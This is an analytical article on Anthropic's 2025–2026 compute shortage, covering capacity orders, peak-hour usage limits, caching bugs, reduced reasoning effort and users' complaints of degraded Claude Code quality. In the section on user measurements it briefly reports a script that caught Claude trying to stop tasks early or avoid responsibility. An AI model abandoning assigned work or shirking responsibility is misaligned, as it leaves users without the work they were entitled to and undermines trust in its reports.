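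The extra $3.4 billion looked riskier when Anthropic was placing the orders, because it was nine times the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Anthropic was already making a bold bet by spending that same amount on the compute it had, since its revenue had to grow ninefold in a year just to cover it. By late 2025 it had much better evidence of demand, but orders took 12 to 18 months to arrive, so anything it ordered then would have come in late 2026 or 2027.

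OpenAI is an imperfect comparison. Amodei said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors, and that some of them did not seem to have "written down the spreadsheet". Friar's remarks and the closure of Sora suggest that OpenAI had not bought enough compute either, but it could still take on customers whom Anthropic could not serve reliably. David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but had moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down. Losing a customer may cost a company years of revenue. That risk is a reason to buy more compute, and the simple newsvendor model leaves it out.

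Analysts disagree about how much capacity to buy. Those at Bank of America expect demand for AI compute to exceed supply until at least 2029. If they are right, a company that buys too much should easily use the excess or find a buyer for it. But the company would most need to sell its spare compute if demand for AI fell, and then its competitors would be selling too.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave easily. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Anthropic can't cut back as easily with its own suppliers, many of which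 are counting on minimum payments for years. Understanding AI similarly argues that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments in the years ahead if growth keeps slowing.

Third-quarter revenue supports their caution. In April, Anthropic's run rate had tripled in three months. If the company had somehow bought enough compute for two more quarters of that growth, it would have been ready for nine times the demand, but third-quarter revenue was only 3.6 times that of the first quarter.

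Anthropic has become much less cautious. At the end of 2025 it had promised its suppliers at least $54.6 billion in purchases, and by the end of June the figure was about $265.6 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* sets its recent commitments beside Amodei's warning about bankruptcy. The increase suggests that Anthropic no longer thought its earlier orders were adequate. It doesn't prove that Amodei had changed his mind, because a company whose revenue has multiplied can safely promise more.

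### How Anthropic divided its compute

Anthropic's compute grew little during the surge, according to its accounts. The table's figures for quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure are approximate because they are calculated from totals, percentages and growth rates reported by Tom's Hardware, Hindustan Times, CNN Chile and thezvi.

| Quarter | Compute spending | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue per compute dollar |
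|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | – | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.5x | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5x | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | 1.4x | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | 1.2x | $1.39 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | 1.6x | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | 1.8x | $1.72 |

In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled while its spending on compute rose by only about 15%, the smallest increase in the table. Spending measures capacity only roughly, because the price of a chip-hour varies. But to handle so much new demand, Anthropic probably had to get far more out of each chip, take chips from other work or turn users away.

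The last column has two explanations. Anthropic claims that better models have made its technology more efficient to develop and serve. It also told investors that the compute it had bought in advance "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so each dollar of compute brought in more revenue when demand jumped. The timing suggests the second effect was large. Revenue per compute dollar barely moved in late 2025 and then doubled in a single quarter. It fell again in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had more compute and was paying more for much of it.

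The increase also fits Amodei's remark to Patel in February that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, when revenue was furthest above the top of its plan. By that reasoning, the profit was partly a sign that Anthropic had too few chips.

Anthropic used most of its compute for its own work, even though customers wanted more than it could supply. Tom's Hardware divides the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 into $2.38 billion for paying customers, at most $640 million for free users, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers accounted for about 27% of the total, down from 44% a year earlier.

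Anthropic also used only a small part of its increase in compute spending to serve paying customers. It spent $6.6 billion more on compute than in the first half of 2025, of which about $1.4 billion went to serving those customers and at least $4.7 billion to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its research and internal compute to paying customers in early 2026, it could have spent 25% more on serving them.

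The shortage was therefore partly a choice. Anthropic assigns its shared compute where it expects the most benefit, according to CNN Chile, but does not disclose how it judges this. In February Amodei had said that demand decides the split, and that if customers want more than the company expected, "research gets squeezed". The half-year figures show little sign of such a squeeze, although one that lasted only a few weeks or affected only the busiest hours might not appear in them. More efficient models may also have let Anthropic serve many more tokens with a smaller share of its chips.

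Anthropic had good commercial reasons to protect its research. Amodei pointed out that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. Patel thought if a company stopped training, its profits would last about two months. Anthropic's engineers also used some of the internal compute for their own coding.

But the choice was expensive, because in the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. When it turned away a business that paid by the token, it lost that revenue immediately. Subscribers had already paid for the month, so tightening their limits saved some computing and lost no revenue unless they cancelled.

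## Peak-hour limits on subscribers

In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move subscribers' work away from the busiest hours of the week. It first offered extra usage at quieter times, then made the five-hour limits run out faster at peak hours.

### Why the busiest hours decide the capacity

People who send Claude a question expect an answer within seconds, so Anthropic needs enough chips for its busiest moment. Computing time left unused overnight can't be saved for the next morning.

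Suppose a service needs 1,000 chips during six peak hours and 600 during the other 18. It must have 1,000 chips but uses only 70% of them on average. If a tenth of the peak work moves to other times, the peak falls to 900 chips and the load at other times rises to about 633. The service can then do the same work with 900 chips, or keep all 1,000 and take on 11% more demand. Spreading the work evenly would bring the largest gain, since the service would need only 700 chips, but 30% of the peak work would have to move.

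These gains don't last long when demand is growing quickly. At the 80x annual rate that Amodei gave for the first quarter, usage grows by 11% in about nine days. Even a perfectly level load would have given the service in the example room for only about a month of growth.

Anthropic acknowledged in April that it had a problem at peak hours. On 21 January, some API users of Sonnet 4.5 had encountered errors and slow responses from 6:00 to 7:26 am Pacific time. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributes this to "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand". Engineers fixed the problem by assigning more servers to the model, which means Anthropic still had some chips it could move that morning.

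Anthropic defined its peak as 5 to 11 am Pacific time on weekdays, which is morning and early afternoon in New York and afternoon in western Europe. The blogger energyxai found in *Claude's off-peak promotion is smart for servers, possibly bad for the grid* that these hours lined up well with the daily peak in traffic through Cloudflare, which handles requests for about a fifth of all websites. This is only indirect evidence about Claude, because the data covers general web traffic and excludes bots, while much of Claude's load comes from agents.

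### The off-peak promotion

From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits outside peak hours, including all weekend. The offer applied to 138 of the week's 168 hours. It covered ordinary chats, Claude Code, Cowork and Claude's add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint on the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans, but not Enterprise. Under Anthropic's terms, the extra usage did not count toward weekly limits, so it did not make heavy users reach their weekly cap sooner.

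The official Claude account on X called the offer "a small thank you to everyone using Claude", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude's usage limits during off-peak hours* (2026). energyxai thought Anthropic wanted to relieve its servers, partly because Claude had a significant outage two days before the offer began, but Anthropic did not say so. The extra usage would have cost Anthropic little because more chips were free during those hours, although researchers could otherwise have used some of them.

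The promotion was a weak way to reduce the peak, because subscribers got the extra usage whether or not they used Claude less in the busy hours. Someone in Tokyo, where the peak ran from nine in the evening to three in the morning, could get twice the usage all day without changing anything. Anthropic has not published how much usage moved out of the peak hours, but it was presumably too little, because the company tightened the peak-hour limits before the promotion ended.

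The blogger also pointed out that moving computing out of the American morning could add to the load on the electricity grid when it is under most strain. Demand is usually highest in the evening, after solar output falls.

### What changed on 26 March

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on Claude Code, announced the second measure on X. On weekdays from 5 to 11 am Pacific time, he wrote, "you'll move through your 5-hour session limits faster than before". The change applied to Free, Pro and Max subscribers. He did not mention Team or Enterprise plans, or API customers. Weekly limits stayed the same. Shihipar advised people with large background jobs to run them off-peak. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* reproduces his statement.

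Anthropic published no multiplier, and The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* notes that the company also gave no token figure for the session allowance, so subscribers could not work out how much they had lost. A dashboard showed them how much of their allowance they had used, but not how Anthropic calculated it.

The effect on a session can still be written down. Let *A* be the session's allowance in tokens and *w* the number of tokens that Anthropic deducts for each one used at peak. A subscriber who uses *x* tokens at peak and *y* at other times runs out when

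*wx* + *y* = *A*

If *w* were 1.5, an invented figure, someone working steadily at a pace that would otherwise use up the allowance in exactly five hours would run out after three hours and 20 minutes and have to wait an hour and 40 minutes. Anthropic may instead have lowered *A* during peak hours, which would have the same effect on a session that falls entirely within them.

The peak covered more of the working day for some subscribers than for others, depending on where they lived. The table gives the peak in local time from 29 March, when European clocks went forward.

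| City | Peak hours | Hours of a nine-to-five day at peak |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 5 am to 11 am | 2 |
| New York | 8 am to 2 pm | 5 |
| London | 1 pm to 7 pm | 4 |
| Berlin | 2 pm to 8 pm | 3 |
| Bengaluru | 5:30 pm to 11:30 pm | 0 |
| Tokyo | 9 pm to 3 am | 0 |

Shihipar's post also gave the peak as 1 to 7 pm GMT, an hour later than the promotion's terms did. The terms were right that week, because American clocks had already changed. A British subscriber who relied on the post would have expected the tighter limits to start and end an hour later than they did.

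Shihipar described the change as a shift in how usage was spread over the week. The Register reported that subscribers suffered no net loss because Anthropic had expanded capacity at other times, but this was accurate only for the two days left in the promotion. Anthropic had announced no lasting off-peak increase to offset the lower peak limits. Subscribers might still use their full weekly allowance if they could work in the evening, but perhaps not if they needed Claude during office hours in New York. Anthropic removed the reduction for Claude Code on Pro and Max accounts on 6 May, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

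### How many people it affected

Shihipar estimated that about 7% of users would "hit session limits they wouldn't have before", most of them on the cheaper paid plans. PiunikaWeb reported that his estimate for Max 20x users was about 2%.

The 7% estimate appears to cover only subscribers who hit the limit for the first time because of the change. In terms of the formula, these are people who used between *A*/*w* and *A* in a session at peak. Those who used less than *A*/*w* noticed nothing. People who had already been reaching the limit would now reach it sooner, and so might lose more than anyone else, but on a literal reading the figure excludes them. Few Max 20x subscribers would have been near the limit of such a large allowance, which would explain the lower figure for that plan.

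The 7% figure is also a share of people, and Anthropic did not say whether "users" included everyone on the free plan. If it did, the total would include many occasional users, and the share of paying subscribers affected could be well above 7%. The share of usage affected could be higher still, since heavy users are the most likely to reach a limit.

Many of the loudest complaints came from Max subscribers, who should have noticed the peak-hour limits least. One Max 20x subscriber reported that a single prompt raised their usage from 21% to 100%. A peak multiplier could do that alone only if the prompt were already enormous or the multiplier were far higher than one that would affect only 2% of the plan's subscribers. Software faults were also draining some subscribers' limits in those weeks, so their reports can't be used to work out *w*.

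### The dispute over disclosure

Complaints began on 23 March, three days before Shihipar's post. Max subscribers said that work they had previously done without trouble now used up their five-hour allowance in an hour or two. PiunikaWeb (2026) described a subscriber on the $200 plan whose meter went from 52% to 68% and then to 91% during a single code change, and kept rising after he had closed everything. Another user reached the limit after three Opus prompts, down from fifteen for the same work. Some couldn't use Claude again until 28 March, presumably because they had reached their weekly limit, which Anthropic later said it had not changed.

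As of early 26 March, Anthropic had not publicly explained any of this. It isn't clear when the new limits took effect. The Register dates them to Wednesday, 25 March, while pforret's timeline gives 23 to 26 March. The first wave of complaints thinned out after about eight hours, which is consistent with either a peak-hour limit or a temporary fault.

Anthropic's terms allowed it to change limits at its discretion, so the argument was mainly about notice. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) contrasted the March announcement of a temporary increase, which Anthropic had publicized through Claude's official account, with that of the reduction, which subscribers learned about from an engineer's posts. The article suggested that many would never hear of the reduction. Shihipar posted on Reddit as well as X, according to pforret, but a subscriber who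 read neither could easily have missed the news.

The promotion's terms strengthen the criticism. Anthropic had written that peak-hour usage would remain unchanged during the promotion and that limits would return to "their standard levels at all hours" after 28 March. Subscribers who planned around those terms were therefore misinformed about their limits.

Anthropic had given subscribers a month's notice of the weekly limits in 2025. But The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code* reports that shortly before the limits were announced, Max subscribers complained of sudden, unannounced cuts to their Claude Code usage, and Anthropic said only that it was working on slow response times. Some subscribers in 2026 therefore had reason to suspect another unannounced cut, and they were at least partly right.

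Replying to critics, Shihipar acknowledged their frustration and admitted that he "probably should not have dunked" on one of them. He treated some extreme cases as possible bugs and suggested that people who resumed long conversations might be losing the benefit of prompt caching. On the same day, OpenAI reset usage limits on every plan for Codex, its competing coding agent.

Users continued to complain. One said that typing "hello" had used 13% of a session, The AI Economy (2026) reported. A Reddit user asked whether the limits were working as intended or were a bug, and whether the change was permanent. On 30 March Lydia Hallie, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said her team was "actively investigating". A few days later she attributed the fast drain on usage limits mainly to the peak-hour limits and to conversations that had grown very long now that Claude could take in a million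 tokens at once. The team had also fixed some bugs, but she said none had led to incorrect charges, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*.

Hallie apologized, but she also advised subscribers to use a cheaper model, start new sessions more often and limit how much text Claude kept in its context. Many took this as blame. PiunikaWeb reported on 3 April that one critic, Alex Volkov, had summed up the message as "you're holding it wrong" and that another, Derya Unutmaz, had canceled his Max plan. Her advice was technically sound, but it was hard to accept from a company that had just reduced the allowance and would not say by how much.

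### Other ways to ration

A peak-hour limit applies when demand is highest, but it affects only people who are close to their allowance, so light users have no reason to wait until the afternoon. The limit is fair in that it stops the heaviest users on each plan first, but it does so regardless of how urgent their work is. A New Yorker with a noon deadline may run out while someone with plenty of allowance left runs a job that could have waited until night.

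Subscribers knew the hours in advance but not the rate, which made planning difficult. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) asked whether teams would reschedule software releases around Claude's peak. The AI Economy compared the system to old phone plans, when people asked friends to call outside peak hours to save their minutes, but those customers knew how many minutes they had. Anthropic could have published a range or a maximum without using more compute, even if it wanted the freedom to adjust the rate from day to day.

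Anthropic could have put requests in a queue instead. Everyone would have waited their turn, whatever their plan, and no chip would have been idle while work remained. If the service in the example had only 900 chips and nobody moved any work, it would be 600 chip-hours behind by the end of the six peak hours. The last person to arrive in that period would wait 40 minutes, and the queue would take another two hours to clear. A 40-minute wait is acceptable for an overnight report but too long for a conversation. Even short waits affect agents more, because agents have to wait at every step. Waiting ten seconds before each of 50 steps adds more than eight minutes to a task.

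An overloaded service without a queue turns away whoever asks at the wrong moment. Claude's chat program does this with a message that it can't respond because of "unexpected capacity constraints". Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* advises people to try again in a few minutes, but they don't keep a place in line. A limit that subscribers can anticipate is easier to tolerate than being turned away this way.

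Higher prices at peak hours would probably have reduced the load most reliably. They give every customer a reason to move work that can wait, including customers nowhere near a limit, and they bring in money for more chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has instead offered off-peak discounts, cutting its API prices by 50% or 75%, depending on the model, between 12:30 and 8:30 am Beijing time. But employers can afford peak prices much more easily than students can. Bills for agents are also hard to predict, and Axios reported in May that ServiceNow and Uber had already spent their AI token budgets for the whole year. Raising the monthly fee would have been less useful, because a subscriber who has paid $30 instead of $20 still has no reason to avoid peak hours.

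Anthropic's method was in effect peak pricing, with subscribers using up their allowance faster at busy hours instead of paying more. Those on paid plans who ran out could buy extra usage and keep working, if they could afford it. These purchases brought in revenue but also put back some of the load on the chips that the limits had removed.

A waiting list for new subscribers would have protected existing ones and made their service more predictable. But it would have turned newcomers away even at night and on weekends, when Anthropic had chips to spare, and sent many of them to OpenAI. It also would not have stopped existing customers from using more, which accounted for much of the growth. Anthropic came closest to this in April, when it tested withholding Claude Code from about 2% of new sign-ups (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

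Making a smaller model the default would have let everyone keep working at all hours, with worse results on difficult tasks. Hallie suggested a voluntary version when she advised choosing Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.6, which she said used up limits about twice as fast. If that ratio reflects the computing involved, moving a fifth of the peak load from Opus to Sonnet would cut peak computing by a tenth, as much as moving a tenth of the work to the evening. Subscribers could better predict their access, but they could predict the quality of the answers only if Anthropic told them about the switch and let them reverse it. The saving would shrink if the smaller model needed more attempts to finish the same job.

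## Bugs and settings that used up limits or lowered quality

In March 2026, the peak-hour limits were only one reason subscribers ran out of usage early. Faults in Claude Code also made it process the same text repeatedly. Anthropic made three changes to the program that lowered the quality of its work, and one of them also used up limits. The faults that used up limits involved prompt caching, which largely determines what a long conversation costs.

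### What a cache saves

Prompt caching lets the server reuse its stored processing of earlier text. The new request must match an earlier one exactly, starting from the first token. If one word has changed, the model must process everything from that word onward again. Adding a message at the end leaves the earlier text unchanged, so an ordinary conversation can reuse the processing for almost all of it.

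The cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use restarts the five minutes at no charge, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Developers can pay more to keep it for an hour. In November 2026, Claude Code requested the one-hour cache for a subscriber's main conversation and the five-minute cache for most of the helper agents it started, according to Anthropic's guide to the program. Once subscribers began paying for extra usage, their main conversation also switched to the five-minute cache.

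Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes, or twice the ordinary price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists a fortieth, with cached text at $0.20 per million tokens and new input at $8.

Most of the March complaints concerned Opus 4.6, which cost $5 per million input tokens, or 50 cents per million for tokens already in the cache. Suppose a conversation grows by 10,000 tokens a turn and reaches 200,000 after 20 turns. The model processes 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 20,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 2.1 million. If the cache works, only 200,000 of those are new, and the other 1.9 million come from the cache. The table leaves out the cost of Claude's answers, which is the same in every case.

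| Cache | Tokens processed afresh | Tokens read from cache | Cost, five-minute cache | Cost, one-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 200,000 | 1.9 million | $2.20 | $2.95 |
| Switched off | 2.1 million | 0 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Misses on every turn | 2.1 million | 0 | $13.13 | $21.00 |

A cache that always misses costs more than no cache, because each request includes a charge for storing a copy that no later request uses. In this example, the fault multiplies the cost by six or seven. The effect is larger late in the conversation. With the one-hour cache, the 20th turn costs about 20 cents if the cache works and $2 if it doesn't.

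The table uses API prices. Anthropic hasn't published how cached tokens count toward a subscriber's limits, so a fault might use up those limits faster or more slowly than the table suggests. Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who announced the peak-hour limits, wrote that a high rate of cache hits "helps us create more generous rate limits", in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 20 February. Anthropic's engineers treated a low rate as an incident, much like an outage. Even a small drop is expensive. If 5% of the text that should come from the five-minute cache isn't found there, rereading all of the text costs nearly 60% more.

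Caches are easy to break. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* describes several past mistakes, such as putting a detailed timestamp in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent at the start of every request. Users can also break the cache by switching models, because each model has its own. Anthropic's advice to save usage by choosing Sonnet over Opus therefore worked best in a new conversation. If a subscriber switched from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 after 100,000 tokens, Sonnet would have to process the whole conversation again, for about 38 cents at API prices. Opus could have reread it from its cache for 5 cents.

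### Limits that drained too fast

A caching bug had drained subscribers' limits less than a month before the complaints of late March, MacRumors reported, and Anthropic had reset the limits to compensate. When limits began to run out too quickly again on 23 March, many subscribers suspected another bug. Max 5x users said in a GitHub issue that about 90 minutes of ordinary agent work had used up a five-hour allowance.

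On 30 March Lydia Hallie wrote that people were "hitting usage limits in Claude Code way faster than expected". Her post drew more than 13,000 likes, according to gu-log's *Claude Code Usage Explosion* (2026). A developer on Reddit claimed to have found two separate cache bugs, but ITdaily's *Anthropic investigates Claude Code usage limits* said Anthropic had not confirmed any. A few days later Hallie mainly blamed the peak-hour limits and very long conversations, but The Decoder quoted no figures from her showing how much each contributed.

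Three weeks later Anthropic gave a different account. It said that a bug introduced on 26 March and fixed on 10 April had made Claude Code miss the cache repeatedly, and that it believed this had caused the reports of draining limits. The bug was still active when Hallie gave her explanation. Her statement that no bug had led to incorrect charges may have been literally true, because Anthropic's servers did process the extra tokens, but subscribers got no benefit from that usage.

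The bug can't explain the first three days of complaints. Some of those subscribers may have run into the peak-hour limits early, and others may have returned to long conversations after the cache had expired. Shihipar suspected these cache misses in late March and promised a separate thread on avoiding them, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, later described an extreme case in which someone leaves a 900,000-token conversation idle for an hour and then sends one more message. He warned that this could use a significant share of a Pro user's limits, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. At Opus 4.6's price for a one-hour cache write, that message would cost $9, almost half the monthly price of Pro.

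### Lower reasoning effort

Anthropic gave a fuller account in a postmortem on 23 April. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline in quality to three changes to Claude Code, which also affected Cowork and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. It says the API was unaffected. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal feedback, partly because the changes reached different users at different times.

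The first change was to effort, a setting that controls how long Claude reasons before it answers. Higher effort generally produces better work but takes longer and uses more tokens. Anthropic set Opus 4.6 to high effort when it added the model to Claude Code in February. Some users found Claude occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

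Medium effort had slightly lowered quality in Anthropic's tests, but it was much faster on most tasks, and the company decided the speed was worth the loss. A small average loss can hide a large one on the hardest tasks, which may be why engineers working on long, complicated tasks complained so strongly. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic announced the new default in a Claude Code pop-up and later added a startup notice and a selector for the setting. Most users stayed on medium, but they may have been content with it or may not have noticed the change. One developer told Cherny on the forum Hacker News that they had learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's work collapsed, and that they had lost perhaps a day repairing the damage. Pro subscribers who used Cowork or the desktop version of Claude could not change the setting, according to *Anthropic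 is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

On 6 April Cherny, writing as bcherny, still defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. He said Anthropic would test high effort for Team and Enterprise customers. The next day Anthropic restored high effort for everyone. When it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it set that model's default one step above high.

### Reasoning cleared on every turn

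The second change was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume idle conversations. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so later turns include a record of why it made an edit or chose a tool. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided that Claude Code should remove the old reasoning once at that point, so that it would send less text.

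Because of a bug, Claude Code removed Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost its reasoning about the current task too. It kept working, but with less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The same bug also used up limits faster. Each removal changed text in the middle of the conversation, so the new request no longer matched the cached copy. In the example above, a conversation that missed the cache on every turn cost about seven times as much as it should have with the one-hour cache. The real increase was probably smaller, because part of each conversation came before the break and removing the reasoning also shortened the conversation.

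The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which the tests apparently did not cover. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to notice. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

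Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case, but the developer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem. He estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in ones he had recently started. Willison is an unusually heavy user, but heavy users were also the most likely to complain about their limits.

### A limit on words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more output tokens. So when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail.

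Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, it ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company did not name the evaluation or give a margin of error, so it is hard to know how much users would have noticed in the four days the instruction was in place.

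InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the withdrawal. The user objected to phrases such as "short and concise", so Anthropic may have removed the numerical limits but left more general wording.

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. The reset gave almost a week's usage back to subscribers who had nearly used up their weekly allowance, but very little to those whose week had just begun. It did not make up for the days subscribers had spent locked out in late March. Anthropic also promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to gradually release any changes that might reduce quality.

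The three changes don't explain all the complaints. None of them existed in February, when some users said the decline began, and none was in effect between 11 and 15 April. Nolan quotes a user who replied to the postmortem that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, after Anthropic had fixed everything on its list.

### What users measured

The best-known outside evidence is an analysis posted on GitHub in early April. News reports attributed it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". benvanik (2026) provides a copy of the text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explains that Claude wrote it from his own logs. The logs cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command.

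| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

This is a large change in behaviour, and it fits what other users described. An agent that edits code without reading it first will make more mistakes. The logs are much weaker evidence of what caused the change.

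The analysis attributes the change to shorter reasoning. It estimates that the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month. Claude Code later stopped saving the reasoning text, so the analysis estimates the March figures from the length of a signature attached to each block, which had closely tracked the length of the reasoning. The typical block was about 560 characters at the start of March and 600 after the 12th. Most of the reduction therefore came before Anthropic lowered the effort setting, and lowering it made no visible difference.

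Cherny replied that Anthropic had only hidden the reasoning, to save the time needed to summarize it, and had not reduced it. Claude might therefore have mistaken hidden reasoning for reduced reasoning. But this doesn't explain the February figures, because the logs still contained all the reasoning then. Cherny also said that on 9 February Opus 4.6 had begun deciding how long to think, which matches the timing of the fall. So some of the reduction was probably real, and Anthropic had introduced it openly as a feature of the new model.

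The comparison has other problems. The good period began on 30 January, before Opus 4.6 was available in Claude Code, so that period covers two models. benvanik had also lost most of January's logs. In February he ran one to three sessions at once, and in March sometimes ten or more, across ten projects. His requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Agents working on several unfamiliar projects at once might read less and fail more even if the model had not changed.

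A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This figure is probably of little use, because benvanik wrote the script in response to those failures and it may not have been running earlier.

On Hacker News, in the thread *Issue*, the analysis's author also alleged that Anthropic varied Claude's reasoning according to server load. He said Claude had reasoned at about a tenth of its former depth for a month, but his own estimates put it at about a quarter. The estimates also fit his theory badly, because after 8 March they show less reasoning in the evening and at night than during American working hours. The two lowest hours in his table were 7 and 9 pm Pacific time, long after Anthropic's declared peak ended at 11 am.

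Other users in the thread had noticed no decline, including some who broke their work into small steps. One user found that setting effort to high and switching off the new kind of reasoning restored Claude's earlier performance but used up tokens 40% faster. This suggests that the settings caused much of the decline, although the user who wrote the analysis said he had tried both changes without success.

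Nolan cites two other measurements. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security company TrustedSec, said it had found a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, which tests code for security flaws, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These results show no real decline between the two models, and Veracode didn't compare Claude Code before and after the changes.

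### The charge of deliberate degradation

Many users concluded that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose because it was short of chips. The company wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The accusation covers several kinds of conduct, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

There is no evidence in the published logs that Anthropic secretly substituted a weaker model or cut Claude's reasoning when its servers were busy. It is far more plausible that the shortage made Anthropic more willing to accept lower quality. All three changes were meant to save tokens or processing by shortening Claude's reasoning, reducing the computation needed to resume old sessions, and shortening its answers. Gergely pointed out in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a weaker Claude Code conveniently put less load on the company's servers.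 A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to spend less on idle sessions and used latency, the delay before a response, as an excuse.

Anthropic said it lowered the effort setting mainly to reduce latency, but it also cited token use and said medium effort helped users get the most from their limits. Cherny also mentioned cost. These reasons are hard to separate from a wish to save compute. Shorter reasoning frees chips whatever the motive, and subscribers needed to stretch their limits because Anthropic didn't have enough chips to raise them.

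Anthropic's next decisions are evidence against the harsher view that it lowered quality mainly to save compute. It restored high effort on 7 April and chose an even higher setting for Opus 4.7 nine days later, when it was still short of capacity. If saving compute had been its main aim, it would have had good reason to wait. The caching bug also wasted a lot of compute, so it is very unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to save it.

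benvanik argued that cutting Claude's reasoning would be a false economy in any case, because an agent that gets things wrong has to try again. He put his March usage at $42,121, against $400 in subscription fees. He used the prices of an older Opus model, and at Opus 4.6's prices the total would be about $14,000. Most users do not run fleets of agents, and for simple tasks medium effort probably did save tokens, as Anthropic's tests had indicated.

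Anthropic's denial is also narrower than it may sound, because a model can stay the same while the program around it reduces its reasoning or deletes what it has already worked out. Willison accepted that the models were not to blame but still considered the complaints justified. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes this as a common pattern. Users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and apparent declines in a model often come from the software or servers around it.

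Anthropic's handling of the complaints made the suspicion worse. Nolan reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible, and some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic answered that it had fully documented the technical causes, and in the same statement acknowledged that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Both claims can be true, but they don't establish how much the shortage influenced the decision to lower the effort setting.

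### What outsiders cannot check

Only Anthropic has the messages and test results behind that decision. It has not published the evaluations that showed a slight loss at medium effort, or the number of sessions that the caching bug affected. benvanik asked Anthropic to report how many tokens Claude used for reasoning in each response, so that users could see a reduction even if the reasoning text remained hidden.

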